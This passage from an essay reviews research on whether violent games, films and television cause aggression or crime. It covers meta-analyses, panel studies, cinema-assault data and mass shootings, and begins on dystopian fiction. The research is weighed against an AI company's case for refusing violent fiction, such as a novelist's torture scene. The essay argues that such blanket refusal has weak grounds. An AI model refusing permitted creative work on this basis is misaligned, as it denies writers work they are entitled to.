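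The teams also disagree about ethnicity. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among White participants, a smaller one among Asians and no significant effect among Hispanics, but these differences were significant only in the fixed-effects models. Jay Hull told Scientific American he suspected that American culture, with its individualism and warlike mentality, encourages players to identify with aggressors. Drummond and colleagues think the differences arose because most of the studies of Latinos took place in Laredo, Texas, and used unusually well-tested measures of aggression. They found no significant difference between the groups in their own data. Their explanation seems better than Hull's because the differences depend on the choice of model, and it doesn't require a theory about national character.

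### Whether better studies find smaller effects

The more important part of Drummond's analysis concerns the quality of the studies. Each study received one point for each of these practices:

1. It used a standardised measure of aggression, which researchers could not alter from one paper to the next.
2. Someone other than the players, such as a ratings board, judged how violent the games were.
3. The measure of aggression had been checked against a clinical outcome, such as a diagnosis of conduct disorder or an arrest.
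4. More than one person reported, for instance a parent and a child.
5. The analysis controlled at least for sex and earlier aggression.
6. The researchers preregistered their analysis.

Studies with higher scores found smaller effects. In the ten studies that scored three or more, the average was 0.012, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.034, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Three of the practices made a clear difference on their own:

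| Practice | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 (17 studies) | 0.113 (11 studies) |
| Independent ratings of the games | 0.028 (12 studies) | 0.079 (16 studies) |
| Clinically checked measure of aggression | −0.005 (5 studies) | 0.070 (23 studies) |

The figure of 0.012 should be treated with some caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Drummond and colleagues had planned to test whether effects fell as the score rose, which they did, but the decision to average the ten best studies separately came only afterwards. The score also somewhat favours one side's own work, since only two of the 28 studies were preregistered and Ferguson, one of Drummond's two co-authors, ran both. *Aggressive Video Games are Not a Risk Factor for Future Aggression* (Ferguson and Wang, 2019), the larger of the two, studied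 3,034 young people in Singapore. Still, the practices are sensible, and it is hard to see why games would make children more aggressive only when researchers use questionnaires they made themselves.

One possible reason is that clinical measures miss mild aggression. A checklist that doctors use to detect serious problems might not register a child who has become a bit ruder. If so, violent games could make children ruder without causing serious problems, and both sets of findings could be correct. Premise 1 would then hold, but premise 2, that the aggression is worth preventing, would be harder to defend.

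Drummond and colleagues also found larger effects in papers whose literature reviews cited no contrary research (0.114) than in papers that cited some (0.032). They take this as a sign that researchers' expectations influence their results. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because researchers who read widely choose better measures.

Effects were slightly smaller in studies with longer gaps between surveys, which Drummond and colleagues say directly contradicts the idea that effects accumulate. Prescott and colleagues had found some evidence for the opposite pattern, but only in their fixed-effects analysis. Neither result tests accumulation very well, because a longer gap does not mean more play. Researchers who ask about a child's games at ten and fights at fourteen are testing whether one answer predicts behaviour four years later, after the child's games have changed.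 An effect could grow in children who keep playing and still look weak in such a study.

### The threshold of 0.10

Before they saw the results, Drummond and colleagues decided to treat any effect below 0.10, the conventional minimum for a small correlation, as too small to support a meaningful link. This threshold was controversial even among the paper's reviewers. One argued for a threshold as low as 0.04, and another for about 0.2.

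They justify the 0.10 threshold by arguing that smaller effects are too small to involve much change in behaviour, and that they may not be real, because ordinary flaws in surveys can produce correlations of that size. For example, teenagers who exaggerate everything for fun will report both more violent games and more fights. These are separate arguments, and a single threshold tends to blur them. If the only concern is that 0.06 may be an artefact, a well-measured 0.06 would be worth taking seriously, but better measurement will not help if an effect of that size is too small to matter.

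Some psychologists think a correlation of 0.05 may be important if it is reliable and accumulates, and opponents of Drummond and colleagues can cite them. Drummond and colleagues reply that neither condition holds in this field. Their evidence against reliability is good, since the effect shrinks with better measures, but their evidence against accumulation is much weaker. Their comparison of better and worse studies is therefore a stronger argument than their threshold for an important effect, and it would be just as strong if they had set that threshold at 0.05.

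### A registered survey and a two-month experiment

People often cite two other studies as evidence that violent games are harmless. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and the same number of their carers. The journal reviewed and accepted the plan before data collection began. Teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and how long they played each. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up the games' official European ratings, and the carers reported behaviour such as fighting and bullying. This avoids the common weakness of having the same teenager rate both the violence of the games and their own aggression.

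Violent gaming had practically no relation to the carers' reports when sex and four self-reported measures of aggressive personality were held fixed (*r* = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). There was also no sign of a threshold beyond which more play went with more aggression. But this was a single survey, so it cannot show whether effects build up. The confidence interval clearly excludes the 0.21 that Przybylski and Weinstein took from earlier research, but it includes Prescott's 0.078 and Drummond's 0.059. A study would need about 2,250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.059 with the usual two-sided test.

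*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression*, the 2025 reanalysis of these data, attributes the null result partly to excessive controls. This is plausible, since controlling for personality can hide a real effect, and it could explain why the correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.01 after controls were added. But it doesn't explain why the correlation was so far below 0.21 before any controls.

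Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) ran a much rarer kind of study in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, randomly assigning people to months of play. They recruited 90 adults in Germany, aged 18 to 45, who had played few or no video games in the past six months. One group played *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which the player controls violent criminals, for at least half an hour a day over two months. Another played *The Sims 3*, in which the player runs a simulated household, and a third received no game. Thirteen people dropped out, which left groups of 25, 24 and 28. The *Grand Theft Auto* group played for an average of 35 hours.

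Everyone took a large set of tests before the two months, at least a day after the last session, and again two months later. On a questionnaire about physical aggression, the average scores were:

| Group | Before | After two months | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 1.99 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| *The Sims 3* | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| No game | 1.94 | 1.87 | 2.08 |

Kühn and colleagues measured 52 outcomes, including empathy, impulsiveness and depression, and made four comparisons for each. With 208 tests, chance alone should produce about ten results below the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, so they divided that threshold by 208 and required a p-value below 0.00024, which none of the differences met.

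Random assignment makes this the only study in this section that could establish cause directly, but it was far too small to detect a modest effect. With about 25 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Under the stricter threshold, the difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Testing the same people before and after helps, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of 0.12, equivalent to a correlation of 0.06. The experiment is evidence against the idea that playing a very violent game heavily transforms ordinary adults. It provides little evidence about children, whom defenders of the General Aggression Model consider more susceptible.

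### The Czech study

Most of the studies that Prescott and Drummond pooled surveyed people only twice, so they could not properly separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy*, tried to do so with four surveys six months apart, from June 2021 to December 2022. They started with 3,010 Czech adolescents, but only 1,052 took part in the last survey. The abstract gives their ages as 13 to 17, but the participant table lists 11 to 16 at the first survey.

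Lacko and colleagues looked up the games that participants named on Common Sense Media, which reviews games for parents and scores their violence from 0 to 5. Two trained students rated the violence of the 826 titles the site had not covered. The study measured each participant's exposure by the highest score among the games he or she named. Participants also rated statements about their own physical and verbal aggression.

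The statistical model, a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, gives each person a stable level of aggression and of game violence, and then follows the deviations from those levels. In simplified form:

A(t) = a × A(t − 1) + b × G(t − 1) + chance

Here A(t) is how far a teenager's aggression at survey t is above or below their usual level, and G(t − 1) is the same for game violence at the previous survey. The within-person effect of games, *b*, should be positive if the General Aggression Model is right.

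Between people, there was a clear link. Teenagers who generally played more violent games were generally more physically aggressive (*r* = 0.24) and more verbally aggressive (*r* = 0.12). Within people, none of the six effects of games on later aggression was significant:

| Later outcome | First to second survey | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical aggression | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
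| Verbal aggression | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Lacko and colleagues describe most of the within-person effects of games as negligible. But under the guidelines they adopted, which count 0.03 as small and 0.07 as medium, two of these estimates are medium-sized and point towards less aggression after more violent games. The intervals extend about 0.09 either side, so the study can't rule out a small effect in either direction. It gives stronger evidence that the link seen across people mostly reflects lasting differences between them than that games have exactly zero effect.

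The results for the reverse path, from aggression to games, were inconsistent. Teenagers who were more physically aggressive than usual at the third survey then played more violent games (β = 0.12), but those who were more aggressive than usual at the first survey then played less violent ones (β = −0.10). The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have disrupted the early surveys. The results could also be due to chance. Three of the 24 paths tested were significant, and one or two probably would be even if there were no real effects.

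Other studies have also tracked changes within the same people. Lacko and colleagues describe two three-wave studies by Zhaojun Teng and others, in which teenagers who played more violent games than they usually did later became more aggressive or bullied more. In both, the teenagers rated the violence of their own games. A teenager in a hostile phase may notice more violence in the same game, which would make the game look like the cause. Lacko and colleagues also cite a study that used objective records of how long people played two violent games and found no effect on aggressive feelings.

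### The reanalysis and the reply

Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalysed the publicly available Czech data. They accused Lacko's team of drawing causal conclusions from correlations and of misdescribing the General Aggression Model. They also objected to the measures, the amount of missing data and the number of variables in the statistical model. They were suspicious of the finding that teenagers who shared other people's emotions more were slightly more aggressive.

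Researchers who defend the General Aggression Model found that violent games were strongly linked to aggression when they compared different teenagers. But the link was negative within the same person. When a teenager's games became more violent than usual, the teenager later became a little less aggressive, which counts against the model. The only within-person result that favoured the model was that more violent games led to less cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel.

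Lacko and colleagues replied in June 2026. They admitted that they had printed four hypotheses the wrong way round, and they reran their analyses to check the other complaints. The results hardly changed when they handled the missing data differently or used fewer variables. But they reported that the empathy result disappeared when they required the effects to be equal across all the surveys, and also when they controlled for aggression at the first survey.

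Much of the reply concerns how to score game violence. Teng and Bushman's average takes account of playing time, but Lacko's team had asked only how much participants played overall, not how long they played each game, so the average mixes violence with the total amount of gaming. A boy who spends all day on mildly violent games could score higher than one who plays a gory game for an hour. Scoring participants only by their most violent game gives a boy who tried that game once the same score as a boy who plays nothing else. Both methods therefore measure exposure poorly, and better data on playing time would help more than further argument about which to use.

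In the reply, Lacko and colleagues also tested how much the scoring matters by re-estimating their model with the sum, the average and the average multiplied by time. Each alternative changed whether a result was significant in only 4 or 5 of roughly 105 cases, compared with 9 for Teng and Bushman's version of the scores. That version correlated at only 0.88 with the correct averages, and Teng and Bushman had not published the code that would explain why. Lacko and colleagues concede that their own findings also depend somewhat on the scoring.

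Teng and Bushman's best argument is that surveys begin after violent games may already have affected teenagers. Suppose violent games made Adam aggressive when he was eight. By the time researchers first survey him at twelve, that aggression is part of his stable level, which the within-person model removes. A null result would then show only that another six months of games had no further effect.

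Lacko and colleagues answer that if damage had accumulated before the study, older participants should show a different pattern from younger ones, and they found no such difference in the effects of games. They add that the model describes each game as influencing a person's current thoughts and feelings, so its effects should appear as changes within that person. This is reasonable, but it only partly answers the midstream argument, because the youngest participants were already 11. The difficulty for Teng and Bushman is that Adam's stable level also reflects his temperament and upbringing. If the damage does not appear as changes within people, the link found by comparing people cannot show that games caused it, since Ferguson's catalyst model predicts the same link.

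The reply's most serious charge is that the General Aggression Model can accommodate any result. A positive within-person effect would support the model, and a null effect could mean that the damage happened earlier. According to Lacko and colleagues, Teng and Bushman suggested that the negative effect fits catharsis theory, which Bushman has rejected in print since the 1990s. If all three results are compatible with the model, no study of this kind can test it.

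The charge is a fair criticism of how the model's defenders use it, but it does not show that the model is false. They could make the model testable by saying in advance how large the within-person effect should be, at what age and over what period. For example, they might predict a β of at least 0.05 over six months in children under ten who have just started playing violent games. Until they make a prediction like this, a company cannot cite the model as evidence for premise 1, because it is unclear what effect to expect if the model is true.

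### Preschool television and a Chinese school

If the damage happens early, researchers should look at younger children. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (Pagani, Gilker Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a long-running study of children born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. A parent reported how often each child watched programmes or films with a lot of violence at ages three and a half and four and a half. At 15, the 982 boys and 963 girls answered questions about their own behaviour. The analysis controlled for a dozen other factors, including family income, the parents' own antisocial history and the child's aggression at 18 months.

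Boys who had watched more violence reported slightly more aggression of two kinds, and more trouble with the police and courts. There was no significant link for girls. The published confidence intervals are misleading, however. An interval of this kind should have its estimate in the middle, but the one for physical aggression runs from 0.040 to 0.487 around a β of 0.074. Its midpoint is 0.264, which is the unstandardised coefficient, measured in points on the questionnaire. The paper prints standardised coefficients beside unstandardised intervals. Rescaling the intervals to match gives:

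| Outcome for boys at 15 | β | Interval as printed | Interval on the scale of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive aggression (hitting or threatening to get something) | 0.065 | 0.001 to 0.089 | 0.001 to 0.13 |
| Physical aggression | 0.074 | 0.040 to 0.487 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Antisocial behaviour (contact with police and courts) | 0.076 | 0.013 to 0.140 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

The last row does not change because the two coefficients are equal. After the correction, the effect on physical aggression no longer looks as though it could be as large as 0.49. All three effects are small, and their intervals come close to zero. If the researchers had corrected for running eight tests, as Kühn's team did for 208, none of the effects would have been significant.

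Boys whose parents said "often" scored about 0.8 points higher on physical aggression, on a scale from 0 to 32, than boys whose parents said "never". Having a parent with a marked history of antisocial behaviour was associated with about the same difference, so the difference is not obviously negligible. But despite its name, the scale includes mocking people and saying hurtful things behind their backs. The exposure measure is also crude because it rests on one question, which Pagani and colleagues acknowledge parents may not have answered frankly. The control for earlier aggression dates from two years before the first question about television, so a boy who became aggressive at two and then asked for violent cartoons would look like a boy whom the cartoons had made aggressive.

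A much larger estimate comes from China. Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, surveyed 259 pupils from six classes in one school three times in a year. Exposure to violent television, films and games at the first survey predicted aggression at the second (β = 0.39), and exposure at the second predicted aggression at the third (β = 0.15). Aggression at the second survey also predicted exposure at the third (β = 0.20), so violent media and aggression may have reinforced each other.

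The 0.39 is several times the pooled estimates, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Dou and Zhang calculated exposure by multiplying how often pupils used each medium by how strongly they preferred violent content. A taste for violence is close to an aggressive trait, so the score partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Their model also does not separate changes within pupils from lasting differences between them. In their raw data, exposure at the first survey correlated at 0.32 with physical aggression at the second, 0.15 with verbal aggression and 0.19 with indirect aggression, such as spreading gossip. The 0.39 is higher than all three, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that controlling for earlier aggression normally lowers such figures, as it did for Greitemeyer's adults.

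Dou and Zhang say their results refute the catalyst model, because the effect did not differ significantly by sex, family income or whether pupils lived in the countryside or a town. But that model is about temperament and family violence, which they did not measure.

For premise 1, the best pooled estimates of the long-term effect are therefore 0.06 to 0.08, and they are probably too high, because most of the underlying studies could not fully separate the effect of the games from lasting differences between the players. The evidence is thinnest for young children, and the Quebec study does not rule out a small effect on boys. A company could reasonably cite that uncertainty as a reason for caution with children. It would have much weaker grounds for using these studies to refuse the novelist, whose readers are adults, because neither Kühn's experiment nor Greitemeyer's survey found that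 adults who played violent games became more aggressive over the following months.

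## Violent media and violent crime

Violent games could make teenagers slightly more aggressive without making anyone commit an assault. Premise 2, that the measured aggression is harm worth preventing, would be much easier to defend if the effect extended to serious violence. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), a review of research on television, films, games and music, concluded that it does. The review put the correlation with severe violence at 0.13 to 0.32 and compared this with medical effects that doctors consider important, such as aspirin's effect on heart attacks. It also concluded that media violence has a larger effect on milder aggression. These claims are hard to reconcile with later work, in which the best long-term estimates for aggression are only 0.06 to 0.08. If the effect on severe violence is smaller than the effect on shoving, the estimate for severe violence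 should be lower still.

The economists Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, object that the evidence in such reviews does not show that violent media cause crime. Experiments measure outcomes less serious than crime, and survey results may reflect violent people choosing violent entertainment. Some researchers have therefore used crime records to study whether crime changes when a new medium arrives, a violent film opens or a violent game goes on sale.

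### The arrival of television

White South Africans had no television until 1975. The government banned it because Afrikaner leaders thought British and American programmes would give English speakers a cultural advantage. Brandon Centerwall, an American epidemiologist, treated the ban as a natural experiment in The Public Interest (1993). He compared homicide rates among white people in South Africa and the United States with the overall rate in Canada, which was 97% white in 1951. Between 1945 and 1974 the rate rose by 93% in the United States and 92% in Canada, but fell by 7% in South Africa.

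In the United States and Canada, homicide doubled 10 to 15 years after television arrived. Centerwall thought the first children raised on television took that long to grow old enough to commit homicide. He also found that within the United States, white households began buying sets about five years before minority households, and the white homicide rate began to rise four years before the minority rate. He concluded that without television there would be 10,000 fewer homicides, 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer injurious assaults in the country each year.

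Ferguson (2013), in *Television Violence*, objects that American violence rose during a period of racial strife and social upheaval. Centerwall had a partial answer, since Canada's homicide rate doubled without similar unrest. Ferguson's other evidence is harder to answer. Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins found no relation between the arrival of television and violent crime in France, Germany, Italy or Japan. American violence also fell steeply after the early 1990s, while people still had televisions. When Jensen (2001), in *Invention of Television as a Cause of Homicide*, took other social changes into account, the link between television and homicide disappeared, while family breakdown and alcohol use remained important in the United States. Results for Canada and South Africa were similar.

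Centerwall also counted television sets rather than violent programmes. Even if he were right about television, the cause could be something other than violent programmes, such as less time with parents. Studies of children in places that got television late also have conflicting results. In a remote Canadian town that researchers called "Notel", physical aggression among young schoolchildren rose by 160% within two years of television's arrival, while it did not change in two towns that already had television. But when satellite television reached St Helena in 1995, researchers who watched children in the playground found no effect.

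Critics had told Centerwall that television's measured effects on aggression were too small to double the murder rate. He gave the usual defence of small effects, that they matter most at the extremes. In the mid-1950s about one American in 20,000 committed murder each year. If murderers are at the far end of a bell curve of aggression, and television moves 8% of the population from below the old average to above it, the curve shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. That would raise the share of murderers from one in 20,000 to about one in 8,900.

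The arithmetic is correct, but its prediction for games is hard to reconcile with arrest figures. A correlation of 0.06 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, which on Centerwall's assumptions would raise murder by about 60% if everyone went from low to high exposure. Yet as violent games spread, juvenile arrests for murder in the United States fell by 71%, from 3,790 in 1993 to 1,110 in 2004, according to *Myths*, on the website for Olson and Kutner's book about games, *Grand Theft Childhood*. Other changes might have hidden a large rise caused by games, but it seems more likely that murderers are not simply the people who would score highest on a scale that measures shoving and gossip.

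### Violent films and assaults on the same night

Dahl and DellaVigna asked more narrowly what happens to assaults on days when many people watch violent films. Cinema audiences are useful for this because the number of Americans who saw strongly violent films varied from almost none on some weekends to 12 million on others. Trained volunteers for a website rated the films' violence from 0 to 10. Dahl and DellaVigna treated scores of 0 to 4 as non-violent (*Runaway Bride*), 5 to 7 as mildly violent (*Spider-Man*) and 8 to 10 as strongly violent (*Hannibal*). They compared the audiences with nearly 2.3 million police reports of assault and intimidation from 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays between 1995 and 2004. The police data did not cover the largest cities.

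Rain could bias such a study by sending people to the cinema and keeping them off the streets. Dahl and DellaVigna controlled for weather, season, holidays and popular television broadcasts. They also replaced each film's actual audience with a prediction based on its audience the following weekend. A storm on Saturday has little effect on the film's audience a week later, so it should not distort the prediction.

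For each extra million viewers, assaults changed as follows:

| Time of day | Non-violent films | Mildly violent films | Strongly violent films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −0.6% (not significant) | −1.1% | −1.3% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −0.6% (not significant) | −2.1% | −1.9% |

Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevent nearly 1,000 assaults in the United States on an average weekend. *Hannibal*, which drew 10.1 million people on its opening weekend, would have prevented 1,056, or 5.2% of the total. Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday to offset the drop, and there was no effect up to three weeks later.

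Dahl and DellaVigna call the evening drop in assaults voluntary incapacitation. A man watching *Hannibal* at nine o'clock cannot be fighting outside a bar, and neither can a potential victim who is also at the cinema. Violent films prevent more assaults than romantic comedies because they attract more people who commit assaults. Single men aged 18 to 29, for instance, were nearly three times as common in the audience for strongly violent films as in the population.

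Assaults stay down after midnight, when the audience has left the cinema, most likely because people who spend the evening there drink less. The effect was about one and a half times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20. Direct evidence from spending diaries also suggested less drinking, but it was not statistically significant.

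This explanation rests on time and company, so unlike catharsis, it doesn't require films to calm their viewers, and it predicts that non-violent films that appeal to young men should reduce assaults too. Among non-violent films, those most popular with young men had a larger evening effect than the rest (−0.9% per million viewers, compared with −0.4%), though the estimates are imprecise. The explanation also fits Daniel Rees and Kevin Schnepel's finding that crime rises in the host town on match days for college football, which also draws young men. Dahl and DellaVigna point out that football spectators drink.

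Dahl and DellaVigna also tried to separate the effect of a film's content from the effect of its audience. For the hours after midnight, the calculation goes like this:

1. Mildly violent films reduced assaults by 2.05% per million viewers and non-violent films by 0.60%. Assume that the whole difference of 1.45 points arises because mildly violent films attract more potential offenders.
2. Use young men's share of a film's online ratings to estimate how many potential offenders it attracts. By this measure, the gap between strongly violent and non-violent films is 1.718 times the gap between mildly violent and non-violent ones.
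3. If only the audience mattered, strongly violent films should reduce assaults by 0.60 + 1.718 × 1.45, or about 3.09%.
4. The actual reduction was 1.92%, so strongly violent films prevented fewer assaults than their audience would predict. The shortfall is 1.17 points.

The shortfall is consistent with the laboratory experiments, which suggest that strong violence makes some viewers more aggressive. Catharsis predicts the opposite. But the result is only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and depends on the assumptions in the first two steps. Dahl and DellaVigna mention another possible explanation, that a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a strongly violent one with his drinking buddies.

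The laboratory findings and the findings from crime records can therefore both be correct. Experiments compare people who watched a violent film with people who watched a different film, while studies of crime records compare an evening at the cinema with whatever the audience would otherwise have done. Which comparison applies matters a great deal when designing a content restriction. These estimates suggest that there would be fewer assaults after midnight if a milder film kept the same audience, but more if the restriction sent that audience to a bar.

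### Games, films and crime trends

Economists have applied the same reasoning to games. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared sales of the 30 best-selling games with American crime records from 2005 to 2011. They found no sign that games increased crime and some sign of a decrease. An earlier version of their work, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), reported that violent content seemed to increase violent crime, but that time spent playing reduced it by more. Sales of both violent and non-violent games were associated with less crime, including non-violent crime. Catharsis would not easily explain why a non-violent game should reduce theft, but potential thieves staying home to play it would.

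Abhisit Jiranaphawiboon extended the sales data to 2014 in the thesis *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?* and found fewer assaults by young men in weeks when very violent games sold well. But sales are a poorer measure than cinema tickets, because a ticket shows where someone was on a particular evening, while a buyer might play a game for months or leave it unopened for weeks. In ZEW's *Video Games Contribute to Crime Rate Reduction*, Engelstätter warns that restricting violent games might reduce aggressive tendencies in the long term but raise crime in the short term.

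Patrick Markey and colleagues ran four analyses using FBI crime data. According to Healio (2014), a medical news site, one compared crime with annual game sales from 1978 to 2011, one with monthly sales from 2007 to 2011, one with internet searches for tips on playing violent games, and one with the release dates of popular violent games. In the main results, quoted in Reason's *Video Correlation*, annual sales were unrelated to violent crime in the same year or up to four years later. Higher monthly sales coincided with fewer aggravated assaults but were unrelated to homicides.

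Markey has since gone further, writing with Ferguson and Hopkins in *Video Game Play* (2022) that playing games "even appears to decrease real-world violence". If so, any absorbing activity that keeps young men indoors and sober should do the same, so the effect would be a point in favour of games as a pastime, not of their violence. In *Study Finds Violent Games Reduce Violence* (2013), the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun, which had little to gain from scepticism, told readers to treat welcome correlations as critically as the ones used to blame games.

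Markey and colleagues argued in 2015 that gun violence in films rated PG-13, which are aimed partly at teenagers, was unrelated to trends in real violence. The researchers they had criticised replied in *Distinguishing Hypotheses From Hyperbole in Studies of Media Violence* that trends in youth gun violence do match gun violence in the films, though not closely enough to show cause. In *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas*, Jamieson and Romer (2021) propose looking instead at the proportion of violence that involves guns, which they argue should be more sensitive to what people see on screen than the total number of homicides.

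Their measure is a reasonable way to study whether television influences the choice of weapon, which matters because guns are so lethal. But it would not show that television makes anyone want to kill. Ferguson's catalyst model predicts that violent people will copy methods from the screen. Comparing national trends is also a weak method for either side, since almost any two things that rise over 20 years will correlate.

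All these designs have trouble detecting slow effects. If violent films made boys slightly more violent as adults, the extra assaults would be spread over decades and would not rise and fall with weekend audiences. Dahl and DellaVigna say they cannot test this. Studies that follow individuals can, but they have their own problems. Leonard Eron and Rowell Huesmann found that the amount of television children watched at eight predicted the seriousness of their crimes by age 30, after controlling for earlier aggression, intelligence and social class. Yet in Eron's first report on third-graders in New York, children who watched more television overall were slightly less aggressive. *Exploring the Mediating Effect of Psychological Engagement* describes work by Matt DeLisi and colleagues that linked adolescents' gaming to crime after controlling for other factors, but some unmeasured difference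 between the adolescents could still explain the link.

Crime rates can also hide effects on a few people. If a film prevented 1,000 assaults and inspired one murder, Dahl and DellaVigna's method would show a drop in violent crime. A few studies have looked for especially vulnerable groups. Psychiatric Times' *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal* reports that these studies have generally found no greater effect on young people with autism or with symptoms of depression or ADHD. This is evidence against restricting fiction for people with those conditions, but the people most likely to kill may not have any of them.

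### Mass shootings

The gunmen who attacked a school in Newtown and a cinema in Aurora both played violent games, but so do millions of law-abiding Americans, as The Journalist's Resource points out. Novels come up in such cases too. *Massaging the Medium* describes a 17-year-old in Kentucky who killed a teacher and a janitor and held a class hostage in 1993. Shortly before the attack, he had chosen a Stephen King novel with a very similar plot for a book report. The novel may have given him the idea, or he may already have had it when he chose the book.

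Counting the attackers who played violent games cannot show whether the games contributed. Suppose 70% of young men play them. If 70% of young male attackers also play them, there is no association between playing and attacking. If the share among attackers is 90%, players are almost four times as likely as non-players to become attackers, but a violent disposition might explain both the games and the attacks.

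Average effects in laboratory studies cannot settle the question either. VanderWeele (2019), in *Video Games, Violence, Media, and Suicide*, explains that a small average effect is compatible with a large or even decisive effect on particular people. A direct test would require an impossible number of participants. If one person in a million would commit a mass shooting without violent games, and the games doubled that risk, an experiment would need about 24 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to last for years, since nobody expects 15 minutes of play to cause a mass shooting.

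VanderWeele thinks violent games usually increase aggression a little, but he concludes that reports are not justified in either blaming the games for mass shootings or clearing them, because "we simply do not know." In 2019 he wrote that nobody had done the right studies. He wants one that compares the past gaming of mass shooters with that of the general population and controls for other differences.

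The comparisons that do exist are much weaker. Media Coalition, which campaigns against restrictions on media, says that FBI and Secret Service profiles of mass shooters do not list an attraction to violent games. But a profile might leave out a habit because it is common, so its absence is weak evidence about risk. Centerwall describes two surveys that the broadcaster ABC paid for in the 1970s of young men in prison for violent crimes. The men recalled watching about six hours of television a day as children, roughly twice the average at the time. Their childhoods probably differed from other people's in many other ways, and the figure covers all television, not just violent programmes.

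In the same surveys, 22% and 34% of the prisoners said they had deliberately copied criminal techniques from television, usually with success. This is some evidence that usable instructions in fiction can help people who already intend to commit a crime. It is a better argument for leaving the recipe out of a poisoning scene than for refusing to write the scene.

### What premise 2 can support

Premise 2 is easiest to defend if it is about bullying, insults and minor fights. Someone could reasonably think that even a slight increase in these is worth preventing, particularly among children. But a company that cites assault or murder to justify its rules needs evidence about those crimes, and the best short-term evidence is that violent films reduce the total number of assaults. The possible harmful effect of the films' content appears only in a calculation that depends on several doubtful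 assumptions.

Nobody has ruled out that violent media contributes to mass shootings or has long-term effects on serious violence. That uncertainty might justify precautions that barely restrict writers, such as having the AI stop when a user names a real target and a date. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a novelist's torture scene, because the same uncertainty applies to every violent novel, film and game already on sale.

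## Dystopian stories and the justification of political violence

Fiction might do harm without making anyone more hostile. A novel about a police state could leave a reader calm but persuaded that citizens are sometimes right to bomb a ministry. This worry is about considered judgements rather than impulses or habits, so noise-blast experiments are poor evidence about it. Premise 1 of the argument for restriction becomes the claim that dark fiction makes people more likely to approve of political violence, and premise 2 becomes the claim that this approval is a harm worth preventing.

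### How stories persuade

Narrative persuasion is the influence of stories on beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. A leading explanation is that readers become absorbed in the story, which Green and Brock (2000) call "transportation" in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. An absorbed reader pictures the events, feels for the characters and loses track of facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock suggest that such readers raise fewer objections to the story, experience the events almost as if they had lived through them, and care what sympathetic characters think.

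In most of Green and Brock's four experiments, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers rated their absorption on 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The more absorbed they were, the more they accepted beliefs that fitted the story, for instance that malls are unsafe. On its own, this is weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because people who already fear malls may find the story more gripping. The fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, is more convincing because Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs that fitted the story weakened too. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so a notice saying that a story is invented would probably not prevent it from persuading people.

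The basic finding has replicated fairly well. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact repeats of a 1997 study in which students accepted unsupported claims that fictional characters made in conversation. The repeats consistently found the same effect, but they did not confirm the original study's further finding that students accepted the claims only if the story was set at a school other than their own.

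The effect is small, however. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a non-story message, such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.16 at follow-ups an average of about two months later. For fictional stories alone, the figures were 0.07 and 0.08, and both confidence intervals included zero. Nearly all the studies were about health, and they did not measure how persuasive a story is compared with no message. The effects also vary between audiences. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) tested identical messages on three samples and found that the effects of stories on absorption and counter-arguing differed in size and direction.

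### The dystopia experiments

The main evidence on dystopian fiction comes from Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*. They studied stories about a dark world in which an overwhelmingly powerful government, or something like one, undermines freedom and justice. The participants in their three experiments were:

1. 272 American adults, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs in April 2015.
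2. About 400 students from 28 American colleges, recruited from December 2015.
3. 293 students at one East Coast university in spring 2016, most of them studying politics or public policy.

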